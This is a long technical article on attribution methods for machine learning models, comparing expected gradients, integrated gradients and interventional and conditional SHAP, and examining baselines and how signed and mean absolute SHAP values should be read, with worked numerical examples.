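Expected gradients scored best on 17 of the 18 metrics. On the other, it scored 0.919 and integrated gradients scored 0.920. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 flips of a fair coin. But the metrics are not independent, because they share the same data and often the same rankings, so this p-value overstates the evidence.

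Expected gradients beat integrated gradients by only small margins, partly because a model that learned the benchmark's target perfectly would be linear. For a linear model, expected gradients is identical to integrated gradients with the mean input as the baseline. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about highly nonlinear models. Plain gradients did about as badly as random scores on the metrics that depend on sign. A linear model has the same slope at every input, so the slope cannot show whether a feature's present value raises or lowers a particular prediction.

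### Shapley values and SHAP

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) explains the Shapley value through a common practice in banking. When two forecasts of credit losses differ, analysts start from the old inputs, replace them with the new ones one at a time, and attribute to each input the change in the forecast when it is replaced. These attributions always add up to the total difference, but they depend on the order of replacement if the inputs interact. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each input's attribution over every possible order.

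If both features in the product x3·x4 start at 0, whichever changes first has no effect because the other is still 0, and the second receives the entire product. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each receives x3·x4/2.

For d features, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

φj = sum over all S without j of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · (v(S with j) − v(S))

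where |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, which means 2^d values, or about a million for 20 features.

SHAP applies this formula to a single prediction. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so v has to specify what happens to the unknown features. There are two main choices:

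interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, X′rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

The interventional version of SHAP takes the known features xS from the input and the unknown features X′rest from a random baseline, regardless of the known values. The conditional version averages the output over cases that share the known values. According to *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP with conditional expectations, but practical implementations often use the interventional version.

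*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that the two versions coincide when the features are independent. In the running example, v is 1 when no feature is known. Learning x1 always adds x1, and learning x2 always adds x2² − 1, because it replaces the mean of x2², which is 1, with its actual value. Learning x3 adds nothing if x4 is unknown, because x4 has mean 0, and adds x3·x4 if x4 is known. The SHAP values are therefore x1, x2² − 1, x3·x4/2 and x3·x4/2, the same as the expected-gradients attributions.

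Interventional and conditional SHAP can give different attributions when features are dependent. Suppose a model's output is x1, and x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation 0.8. At the input (2, 1), interventional SHAP gives 2 to x1 and 0 to x2. In conditional SHAP, learning that x2 = 1 before x1 is known raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, but learning it after x1 is known changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives 1.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2, although the model ignores x2.

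Sundararajan and Najmi regard such attributions as misleading, because an auditor who sees a large score for a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and conditional SHAP still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They also found a problem with estimating conditional SHAP directly from the data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset, knowing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature in each order then receives all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same attribution. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar the values have to be.

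The interventional version also has a weakness, because it can combine features from two people into a case that could never occur, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight. Hentschel notes that defenders of the conditional version want explanations to stay close to realistic data, even if that requires conditional distributions that are hard to estimate. As with squared slopes, the choice is between measuring how the model responds to a feature and measuring how the feature is associated with the output.

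### Where expected gradients and SHAP differ

Integrated gradients is a kind of Shapley value that economists know as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link by dividing each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. When these steps are taken in random order, the features advance at roughly the same pace, and the path from baseline to input approaches a straight line as the steps shrink. The ordinary Shapley value instead moves each feature all the way in one step.

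Expected gradients averages Aumann–Shapley values over the baselines. Interventional SHAP averages ordinary Shapley values over the same baselines. For an additive function, a sum of terms that each involve one feature, both methods give each feature the change in its own term. For a product of two features they also agree, because the line and the two orders give the same result:

(x3 − x′3)·(x4 + x′4)/2

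Expected gradients and SHAP also agree on products of any number of different features. Writing each feature as its baseline value plus its change expands the product into a sum of terms, and both methods divide each term equally among the features whose changes it contains. The running example contains only additive terms and a product of two different features, so the methods agree on it for every baseline distribution, even one with correlated features.

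They differ when a feature appears in an interaction with a power above 1. For the function u²·w, with u and w independent and standard normal, the attributions are:

| Method | Feature u | Feature w | At u = 1, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | w·(u² − 1)/2 | w·(u² + 1)/2 | 0 and 3 |
| Expected gradients | w·(2u² − 1)/3 | w·(u² + 1)/3 | 1 and 2 |

The attributions in each row add up to u²·w, which is 3 at this input, because the mean output is 0. SHAP assigns 0 to u here because u² equals its population mean of 1, so fixing u at its value doesn't change the average output, whether or not w is known. Expected gradients assigns u a third of the total because u and w change together along each line.

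Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function (x1 + x2)³, using a baseline of 0 and the input (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value attributes 170 and 46. The difference comes entirely from the mixed terms. For example, integrated gradients splits 3·x1²·x2 between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2:1, matching their exponents, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

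A function with a kink can produce a larger disagreement. For the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 and the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, which alone determines the output along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case with the input (5, 1), but the formula gives ½ each there too.)

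Axioms do not settle the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each is the only method to satisfy a particular list of axioms, and the lists differ in one property. Integrated gradients has proportionality, which produces the 5:1 ratio. The Shapley value has demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising the feature never lowers its attribution. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims in the original integrated gradients paper. They give four sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies.

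Practical differences may matter more. Integrated gradients requires a model with usable gradients, so its standard form doesn't work for tree ensembles. Shapley values require only the model's outputs, but computing them means evaluating the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline. For an image with a black baseline, these mixtures are patchworks of real and black pixels, whereas integrated gradients uses dimmer versions of the same image.

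### GradientSHAP

Some software implements expected gradients, with optional noise, under the name GradientSHAP. The version in Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, is based on code by SHAP's primary author. For each sample, Captum adds random noise to the input, picks a random baseline and a random point on the line between them, and computes the slopes at that point. It multiplies the slopes by the difference between input and baseline and averages the products. By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 0, so the calculation is the expected-gradients algorithm.

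If we add noise with standard deviation σ to the input, the attributions explain the average prediction in a neighbourhood of that input. In the running example, the attribution for x2 becomes x2² + σ² − 1, while the others stay the same on average. The attributions no longer add up to the original prediction minus the mean baseline prediction.

Captum's default of five samples is very small. At the input (2, −1, 1, −2), the exact attribution for x2 is 0, but an estimate from five draws has a standard error of about 1.03, as large as the contribution of x2² to the output. Erion and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized after 100 to 200 baselines.

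Captum's documentation page *attribution algorithms* states that the result approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the baselines. These conditions are stricter than necessary for interventional SHAP. The running example is not linear, yet the two methods agree exactly, and they would still agree if its features were correlated. Independence matters only if the user wants conditional SHAP values.

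*X-CAL* (Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected gradients formula, under the name "gradient-SHAP", to find the regions of a turbulent flow that most influence each variable in a compressed representation. The name can be misleading because, for a neural network with strong interactions, these values can differ from interventional SHAP values even with unlimited samples.

### Which inputs should serve as baselines?

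Erion and colleagues draw baselines from the whole training set by default, so that the attributions explain how a prediction differs from the average prediction. They suggest using a narrower set of baselines for more specific questions. The baselines could be images of ones when explaining why a model classified a digit as a seven rather than a one. They could be other 80-year-olds when explaining an 80-year-old patient's predicted risk of death, which would stop age from dominating the explanation.

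The attributions also depend on how features vary together in the baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a function that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the mean output over baselines from this distribution is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. If each feature's baseline value is instead drawn independently from that feature's own distribution, the mean output is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide.

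Hentschel objects to averaging over the data, arguing that an explanation should show why the model departs from a neutral prediction, the one it would make without information about the case. For regression, this is the mean outcome. Predictions on the training data may average to this value, but most individual baselines have predictions well above or below it. Hentschel therefore averages integrated gradients only over inputs whose prediction is neutral. In practice, this means giving more weight to observations with nearly neutral predictions and adjusting the weights until the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.

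A regression example in Hentschel's paper shows the effect. The model is (x1 − 1)² + x2 with independent standard normal features, so the neutral prediction is 2. At the input (0, 0) the output is 1, which leaves a shortfall of 1 to explain. Expected gradients assigns −1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Hentschel's method assigns about −0.56 and −0.44, because its baselines are inputs with a neutral prediction, and their average x2 is about 0.44. These baselines also resemble each other more, so expected gradients needs about 3.8 times as many to estimate the attributions with the same precision.

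This approach does not satisfy linearity, the property that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. For a model that consists of x2 alone, the neutral prediction is 0 and the attribution to x2 is its value, x2. Adding (x1 − 1)² to the model changes this attribution to about x2 − 0.44, even though the two features do not interact. With baselines from the data, the attribution is x2 in both cases. The effect on global scores can be small. Over a million inputs, the mean absolute attribution was 1.78 for x1 and 0.80 for x2 with expected gradients, and 1.68 and 0.87 with Hentschel's method.

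Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, object to choosing baselines among the inputs, because even averaging over the data relies on a choice of reference inputs to represent missing information. They instead define missing information through the model's output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method plots a smooth path from the actual prediction to this uniform one, changes the input in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow the path, and accumulates slopes along the way. Completeness holds relative to the input the method finally reaches, where the model's prediction may not be exactly uniform.

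On six image classifiers, Martino and Tschiatschek found the clearest improvement on one metric, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and competitive results on the others. Their reference is a uniform prediction across the classes, while Hentschel's reference for classification is the overall class frequencies. If 1% of patients have a disease and the model predicts a 10% risk for one patient, the features would have to account for a rise from 1% under Hentschel's reference but a fall from 50% under the uniform one.

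## Why do signed SHAP values average to zero?

If the explained inputs and the baselines come from the same distribution, every feature's SHAP values average to exactly zero when their signs are kept, however much the model depends on the feature. The same holds for expected gradients. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, both methods give the four features attributions of x1, x2² − 1, x3·x4/2 and x3·x4/2, respectively, and each attribution has mean 0 over the standard normal population.

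Completeness explains part of the result. The attributions for one prediction add up to that prediction minus the mean baseline prediction, so their averages over the population add up to the mean prediction minus itself, which is zero. But a positive average for one feature could still offset a negative average for another. The proofs below show that each feature's average is zero, whether the features are correlated or independent.

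### Three proofs

In conditional SHAP, the payoff for a set S of known features is E[f(X) | XS = xS]. Its average over the population is E[f(X)] for every S, because the average of conditional averages is the overall average. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences between payoffs, so its average is the same weighted sum of differences between the averaged payoffs. The averaged payoffs are all equal, so these differences are 0 and every feature's average SHAP value is 0. In the example, the payoffs 1 + x1 (when x1 is known), x2² (when x2 is known) and 1 + x3·x4 (when x3 and x4 are known) all average 1, the payoff when nothing is known.

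For interventional SHAP, we can work with one baseline at a time, since Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, also prove that the SHAP value is the average over single baselines. With baseline x′, the payoff is v(S) = f(xS, x′rest). Swapping the input and the baseline turns this into f(x′S, xrest), which is the old payoff for all the features outside S. Adding feature j to S in the new game therefore removes j from the complementary set in the old one. The change in payoff is minus the contribution that j makes in the old game when the features arrive in reverse order. Every order has the same weight as its reverse, so

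φj(x′, x) = −φj(x, x′)

If the input x and the baseline x′ are independent draws from the same distribution, the pairs (x, x′) and (x′, x) are equally likely, and each feature's attributions for the two pairs cancel in the average. For the input (2, −1, 1, −2) and the baseline (1, 0, 2, 1), the attributions are 1, 1, 0.5 and −4.5. Swapping the input and the baseline changes them to −1, −1, −0.5 and 4.5.

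Game theorists call the property behind this step self-duality. *Duality and anti-duality for cooperative game theory with economic applications* (Oishi, 2015) defines the dual of a game as the game that gives each coalition S the value v(N) − v(N∖S), where N is the set of all players, and notes that a game and its dual have the same Shapley value. The swapped game is the constant v(N) minus the dual, so its Shapley values have the opposite sign. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) explains that in a voting game, self-duality means a voter's power is the same whether we measure it by the coalitions that can pass a proposal or by those that can block one.

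In expected gradients, each draw multiplies xj − x′j by the slope at x′ + α·(x − x′). Swapping x and x′ and replacing α with 1 − α reverses the path but gives the same point on it, so the slope is unchanged while xj − x′j changes sign. Since α and 1 − α are both uniform between 0 and 1, the reversed path is as likely as the original, and the average is again zero. For the same input and baseline, reversing the earlier draw with α = 0.25 turns its products of 1, 0.5, −0.25 and −5.25 into −1, −0.5, 0.25 and 5.25.

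When features are independent, the decomposition used for Sobol indices gives a simpler explanation. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) restates the known result that SHAP then divides each term equally among the features in it. Every term except the constant has mean zero, so each feature's SHAP values also average to zero.

Signed interventional SHAP values average to exactly zero, even in a finite dataset, if the same rows serve as inputs and baselines and the calculation covers every pair of rows. A nonzero average under these conditions indicates an approximation error or a bug.

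### Zero attributions and zero slopes

A signed average SHAP value near zero therefore doesn't indicate whether a feature is important. The average is 0 both for a feature that the model ignores and for one that determines every prediction. A zero average gradient, in contrast, means that the upward and downward slopes balance. In a population where x2 has mean 1, the average gradient for x2 is 2, but its signed average SHAP value is still 0 if the baselines come from that population.

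*InstaSHAP* (2025) warns against a similar mistake with single predictions. In the function cos(2π·x1) + sin(2π·x2), with features uniform between −1 and 1, the SHAP value of x1 is cos(2π·x1). This is zero at x1 = 0.25, although the function depends on x1. The paper proposes checking whether the variance of the SHAP values over the population is above zero. Because their mean is zero, this variance equals the mean squared SHAP value. In the running example, it is 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0.25 each for x3 and x4.

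### Explaining one group against another

Signed averages become informative when the explained inputs and the baselines come from different groups. By completeness, they then add up to the difference between the groups' mean predictions:

sum of signed averages = mean prediction for the explained group − mean prediction for the baseline group

Suppose group B is the standard normal population of the running example, and group A has the same variances and independent features but different means. The signed averages for group A with baselines from group B are:

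| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in group A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Mean in group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Signed average attribution | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The mean prediction is 0.5 + 2 + 2 = 4.5 in group A and 1 in group B, so the attributions account for the whole gap. Explaining group B against group A would reverse every sign. The signed averages measure each feature's contribution to the gap, not its importance. If x2 had the same distribution in both groups, its signed average would be 0, even though it has the largest variance of any term in the model.

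A feature can contribute to a gap in mean prediction between two samples even if its own distribution is the same in both. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with the model x·z + y + z. The reference rows are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and the target rows are (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once in both samples, but the mean prediction falls from 8.67 to 7.67 because large values of x no longer occur with large values of z. Averaging interventional SHAP values over all nine pairs of reference and target rows gives −0.5 to x, 0 to y and −0.5 to z.

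A feature whose attribution is near zero relative to the whole population can have a larger one relative to a narrower baseline group. Merrick and Taly explain why a model gave one rejected loan applicant a default score of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose mean score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all had attributions of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, whose mean was 0.05, these attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

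Another way to compare two groups is to explain both against a shared background and subtract one group's signed averages from the other's. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* does this for simulated loan applicants. In one scenario, the simulation under-reports women's defaults and understates their job histories. The two biases offset, so women and men have nearly the same mean predicted risk, but the differences for individual features reveal both biases. The tutorial notes that if women's recorded incomes are lower than men's, the attributions cannot show whether the incomes really differ or the records are wrong.

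The shared background has no effect on the differences in that simulation. Each decision tree in the model uses only one feature, so the model's log-odds output is additive and the background shifts both groups' averages equally. When features interact, the background can change how much of the gap is attributed to each one. If the background in the running example had mean 0 for x3 and 1 for x4, the differences between groups A and B would be 1.5 for x3 and 0.5 for x4, instead of 1 each.

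### Dividing up a classifier's accuracy

For a classifier, the signed average can also be informative if the explained output is the probability of the true label. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, call this average a global Shapley value. If f_y(x) is the predicted probability of label y, then

sum of global Shapley values = E[f_Y(X)] − E[f_Y(X′)]

where Y is the true label of X and has no connection with X′. The first term is the accuracy we would get by choosing labels at random according to the model's probabilities. The second is the accuracy of the same procedure when the model sees an unrelated input.

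Averaging SHAP values for the probability of the true label compares the cases with each label to baselines from the whole population. Suppose a single feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label matches it 90% of the time, and the model correctly gives the matching label a probability of 90%. The SHAP value is +0.4 when the true label matches the feature and −0.4 when it does not. The average is 0.9·0.4 − 0.1·0.4 = 0.32, which is the difference between the average probability the model gives the true label, 0.82, and the baseline average, 0.5. If we always explained the probability of label 1 instead, the average would be 0.

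Frye, Rowat and Feige applied a variant of this score to a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They averaged only over orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, rather than over every order. The variant attributed about 3% of the model's accuracy to sex, the largest share of any feature, whereas the ordinary global Shapley value for sex was relatively small. The variant credits sex for what it reveals about features later in the order.

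Global Shapley values can also be negative. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial dataset whose variables can be read as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Sicker patients receive more treatment, so treatment and death tend to occur together, but among equally sick patients, treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. Interventional SHAP gave treatment a negative global value, while conditional SHAP gave both severity and treatment positive values.

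The paper treats the negative value as an error caused by unrealistic combinations of features. The value can't be read as a share of accuracy, but it is consistent with how the model responds. Most patients who die have had intensive treatment, which lowers the model's predicted probability of death, their true label. Conditional SHAP avoids negative values if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, because learning another feature's value then never lowers the average probability of the true label.

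### Finding the direction of an effect

To find a feature's direction, an analyst can look at how its SHAP value changes with the feature's value. For a linear model with coefficient wj, *CIMLA* (2023) and *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) both give the formula

φj = wj·(xj − E[Xj])

This expression averages to zero, but plotting it against xj gives a straight line with slope wj. For a nonlinear model, the analyst can fit a least-squares line to the plot. In the running example, the fitted slopes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as the average gradients.

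When features are independent, the interaction terms in a feature's SHAP value are uncorrelated with the feature, so the fitted slope equals the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation to the model. If the features are also normal, this coefficient equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, which explains the agreement. The plot contains more information than the slope. The points for x2 form a parabola, and the points for x3 fan out from the origin, rising where x4 is positive and falling where it is negative.

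Kim and colleagues instead take the direction from a linear fit to the model's output. They report the fit's fidelity, the share of the output's variance that it reproduces, next to the coefficients. The fidelity is only 0.25 in the running example.

When features are correlated, the slope depends on whether the SHAP values are interventional or conditional. In the earlier example of a model that uses only x1, where x1 and x2 have correlation 0.8, interventional SHAP gives slopes of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, while conditional SHAP gives 0.68 and 0.4.

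### When the background does not match

In practice, signed averages are rarely exactly zero, because most analysts use a small background sample. With 100 random rows as the background for the running example, the signed averages have standard errors of about 0.10 for x1, 0.14 for x2 and 0.05 each for x3 and x4. Explaining more inputs doesn't remove these errors, since every input is compared with the same 100 rows. An average of 0.14 for x2 would be due to the sample, not to a tendency of x2 to raise the output.

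Merrick and Taly found similar uncertainty when they explained one prediction of hourly bike rentals. With 100 baselines, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as baselines, the interval was narrower, from 0.0 to 5.1.

A larger sample does not help if it represents the wrong population. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a model that adds up its features, first with an all-zero background and then with 100 random rows whose values are uniform between 0 and 10. If the explained inputs have that same uniform distribution, the signed average for each feature is 5, the feature's mean, with the first background and close to 0 with the second.

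Deliberately rebalancing the background has the same effect. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues that when one outcome is rare, a background dominated by the common outcome probably exaggerates the SHAP values of the rare cases, and recommends balancing the classes. Suppose 10% of patients die, and a model predicts an average risk of 46% for them and 6% for survivors. The mean prediction is 10% for all patients but 26% for a background with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. If all patients are explained against this background, the features' average signed SHAP values add up to −16 percentage points, entirely because deaths are five times as common in the background as among the patients.

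## What does the mean absolute SHAP value measure?

The mean absolute SHAP value of a feature is the average size of its contribution to a prediction, whether the contribution raises or lowers the output:

global score of feature j = E[|φj(X)|]

Signed SHAP values average to zero when the background matches the explained data, so analysts usually rank features by the mean of the absolute values instead. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, the SHAP values are x1, x2² − 1, x3·x4/2 and x3·x4/2, and their mean absolute values are 0.80, 0.97, 0.32 and 0.32. The features x1, x3 and x4 have equal total Sobol indices, but x3 and x4 score lower than x1 because SHAP gives each of them half of their product, which has a mean absolute value of 0.64.

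### Origin in tree models

The practice goes back to Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They introduced a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values in tree ensembles, models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Explaining a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds, which made it practical to explain a whole dataset. They ranked features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values over the dataset, which gives the same order as the mean.

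Two common scores for tree models were gain, the total reduction in training error from all splits on a feature, and the number of splits. Lundberg and colleagues used two small trees to show that both scores can fall when a model starts to depend more on a feature. The trees predict a risk from two symptoms, fever and cough, with a quarter of the cases in each of the four combinations. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 for any patient with a cough. If gain is the reduction in mean squared error, the scores are:

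| Score | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cough matters more in model B than in model A, and within model B it matters more than fever. The mean absolute SHAP value is the only measure in this table that reflects both facts. Gain and split count fail to do so because they depend on a feature's position in the tree, and model B splits on cough first. Permutation importance, the rise in error after an analyst shuffles a feature's values, also ranks cough above fever in model B.

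The theoretical argument for SHAP in the 2018 paper is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger impact, the feature's attribution must not fall. This property concerns signed local values and does not necessarily hold for averages of absolute values. For example, an attribution that rises from −30 to −10 shrinks in absolute value.

Most of the paper's experiments also test local values. In one, 34 people divided a 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough in model A. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values. In another, the researchers replaced the most negative word feature in each of 2,928 tweets about airlines, and SHAP values identified the most influential negative features better than the other methods. The paper directly compares the mean absolute value with other global scores only on the two trees.

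Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argued in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a collection of local explanations can reveal a model's overall structure, and that each can stay more faithful to the model because it has to describe only one prediction. They also reported that averaging SHAP values gives more power to detect which features the outcome really depends on.

For a mortality model trained on 14,407 people and 79 features, Lundberg and colleagues placed a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values beside a plot with one dot per person for each feature. Many medical measurements had short bars but long tails of dots on the side of higher risk. They concluded that a feature with low global importance can be extremely important for particular people, because the mean combines the size and frequency of an effect in one number.

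### The linear case

For a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of feature j is wj·(xj − E[Xj]), where wj is the coefficient. Its mean absolute value is

E[|φj|] = |wj| · E[|Xj − E[Xj]|]

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is its average distance from its own mean. The root mean square is

√(E[φj²]) = |wj| · √(Var(Xj)) = |wj| · σj

where σj is the standard deviation. Both scores therefore multiply the strength of the model's response by the spread of the feature. In the earlier model of house prices, floor area has a root-mean-square SHAP value of £90,000, the same as its slope per standard deviation. If floor areas are normally distributed, its mean absolute SHAP value is about £72,000.

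The tool *CIMLA* uses the root mean square and justifies it with this linear case. It looks for genes whose regulation differs between two conditions, such as having or not having Alzheimer's disease. It trains a model for each condition, subtracts one model's SHAP values from the other's for each sample, and takes the root mean square of the differences. If every feature has variance 1, the root-mean-square SHAP value in a linear model is |wj|, which is already the usual measure of importance for such models. The mean absolute value is |wj| multiplied by a factor that depends on the shape of the feature's distribution:

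| Distribution of the feature | Mean absolute deviation divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Binary, present in 50% of cases | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.87 |
| Normal | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 0.74 |
| Binary, present in 10% of cases | 0.60 |
| Binary, present in 1% of cases | 0.20 |

Two standardised features with the same coefficient can therefore differ fivefold in mean absolute SHAP value. But this argument for the root mean square depends on how the analyst standardises the features. If each feature were divided by its mean absolute deviation instead of its standard deviation, the mean absolute SHAP value would equal |wj|, rather than the root mean square. The choice between the two depends on which measure of spread suits the question.

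The root mean square does relate usefully to variance. If a model is additive and its features are independent, the mean squared SHAP values add up to the variance of the output. In the running example, the root mean squares are 1, 1.41, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 3.5 rather than the variance of 4 because x3 and x4 interact and their SHAP values always rise and fall together.

### Rare large effects and common small ones

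The mean absolute value and the root mean square rank the features of the running example in the same order, but they can give very different weight to rare effects. Suppose a linear model has a binary feature that is present in 1% of cases, with coefficient 10, and a standard normal feature with coefficient 1. The binary feature's SHAP value is 9.9 when it is present and −0.1 when it is absent. Its mean absolute value is 0.20, a quarter of the normal feature's 0.80. The two features' root mean squares are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1.00.

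The binary feature would rank first by root mean square with a coefficient of 11, but it would need a coefficient above 40 to rank first by mean absolute value.

The mean absolute value and the mean square weight the people with the rare feature very differently. Because the signed values average to zero, positive and negative contributions each make up half of the mean absolute value. The 1% of people with the feature therefore account for one half, and the 99% without it, with contributions of −0.1 each, account for the other half. In the mean square, the 1% account for 99% of the total.

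If the binary feature marks a serious but uncommon illness, the mean absolute value may be enough for a hospital that plans for the average patient, but it would mislead one that wants to know which features can change a prediction drastically. The root mean square gives large effects more weight, but it also cannot distinguish a rare large effect from a common moderate one, as the near tie between 0.99 and 1.00 shows.

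### Four summaries of the same SHAP values

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied what happens when developers see several rankings instead of one. Lundberg, who had introduced the SHAP rankings, was one of the authors. They compared the mean absolute value with three other summaries of a feature's SHAP values:

- the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest
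- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of cases where the feature's SHAP value is among the three largest in absolute size

The summaries of the two features above differ greatly. With only two features, the last row counts how often each one has the larger absolute SHAP value.

| Summary | Binary feature, 1% of cases, coefficient 10 | Standard normal feature, coefficient 1 |
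|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Root mean square | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Range in a sample of 1,000 | 10 | about 6.5 |
| Typical range | 0 | 3.3 |
| Share of cases where it is the larger | 9% | 91% |

The binary feature has the largest range but a typical range of zero, because both percentiles fall among the people who do not have it.

Okeson and colleagues applied the four summaries to two models. The first predicted whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours scored only 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. Large effects on a minority of people can therefore give a feature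 a high mean absolute value, even though this measure gives those effects less weight than the root mean square does.

The second model used data from NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. The white cell count therefore matters for a sizeable group of people, whereas a few outliers may explain the range for red cells. Age ranked first by mean absolute value in both models.

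Before designing the main study, the researchers interviewed ten machine learning developers about their use of interpretability tools. All ten ranked features by mean absolute value, though the researchers had not planned to ask about this. The developers used the rankings to check that a model relied on sensible features, choose features for closer study and explain models to colleagues. Some already knew that the average could hide rare but influential features.

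Seven of the ten returned for the main study, a set of interviews lasting about an hour each. Three participants who worked with medical data saw the NHANES model, and four saw the Adult model. Each participant first explored a notebook with the usual ranking, a plot of every feature's SHAP values and a scatter plot for each feature. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and how they would start debugging it. They then answered the same questions with a second notebook that added the other three rankings.

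Three participants looked for features that ranked highly on every list and became more confident in them. Five looked for disagreements between the lists to investigate. One noticed that capital gain ranked high by mean absolute value but low by frequency in the top three, and traced the difference to outliers. Another examined diastolic blood pressure because of its frequency in the top three and found patients with readings below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped values.

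The additional rankings also made participants less sure of their first answers, as the researchers had hoped. One participant no longer knew which of the four rankings to trust. The plots in the first notebook already contained the information behind all four rankings, but they had not prevented overconfidence. Several participants worried that comparing rankings would take too long in everyday work.

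The study provides good examples of how people use these rankings, but it cannot show that more rankings lead to more accurate conclusions. It did not measure accuracy, and every participant saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the new doubts may have come from spending longer with the model. The second notebook also included suggested uses for each ranking, which participants generally followed.

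### Adding up related features

Analysts often need a single score for several columns. A one-hot encoding, for example, represents a category such as region by one column per region, with a 1 in the column for the correct region and 0 in the others. There are two ways to combine the columns' SHAP values:

sum first: E[|φA + φB + φC|]

absolute values first: E[|φA|] + E[|φB|] + E[|φC|]

Summing the columns' SHAP values before taking absolute values can never give a higher score than taking absolute values first, because contributions with opposite signs cancel in the sum. Suppose three regions, A, B and C, are equally common and have coefficients 3, 0 and −3 in a linear model. For someone in region A, the column for A contributes 2 and the column for C contributes 1, for a total of 3. The totals for regions B and C are 0 and −3. Summing first gives a score of 2, while taking absolute values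 first gives 2.67.

Only the first score does not depend on how the model represents the regions. Exactly one column is always 1, so adding 5 to all three coefficients and subtracting 5 from the intercept leaves the prediction for every real input unchanged. The coefficients are now 8, 5 and 2. Summing first still gives 2, but taking absolute values first gives 6.67. If all three coefficients were 5, region would have no effect on any prediction for a real input, but taking absolute values first would still give it a score of 6.67.

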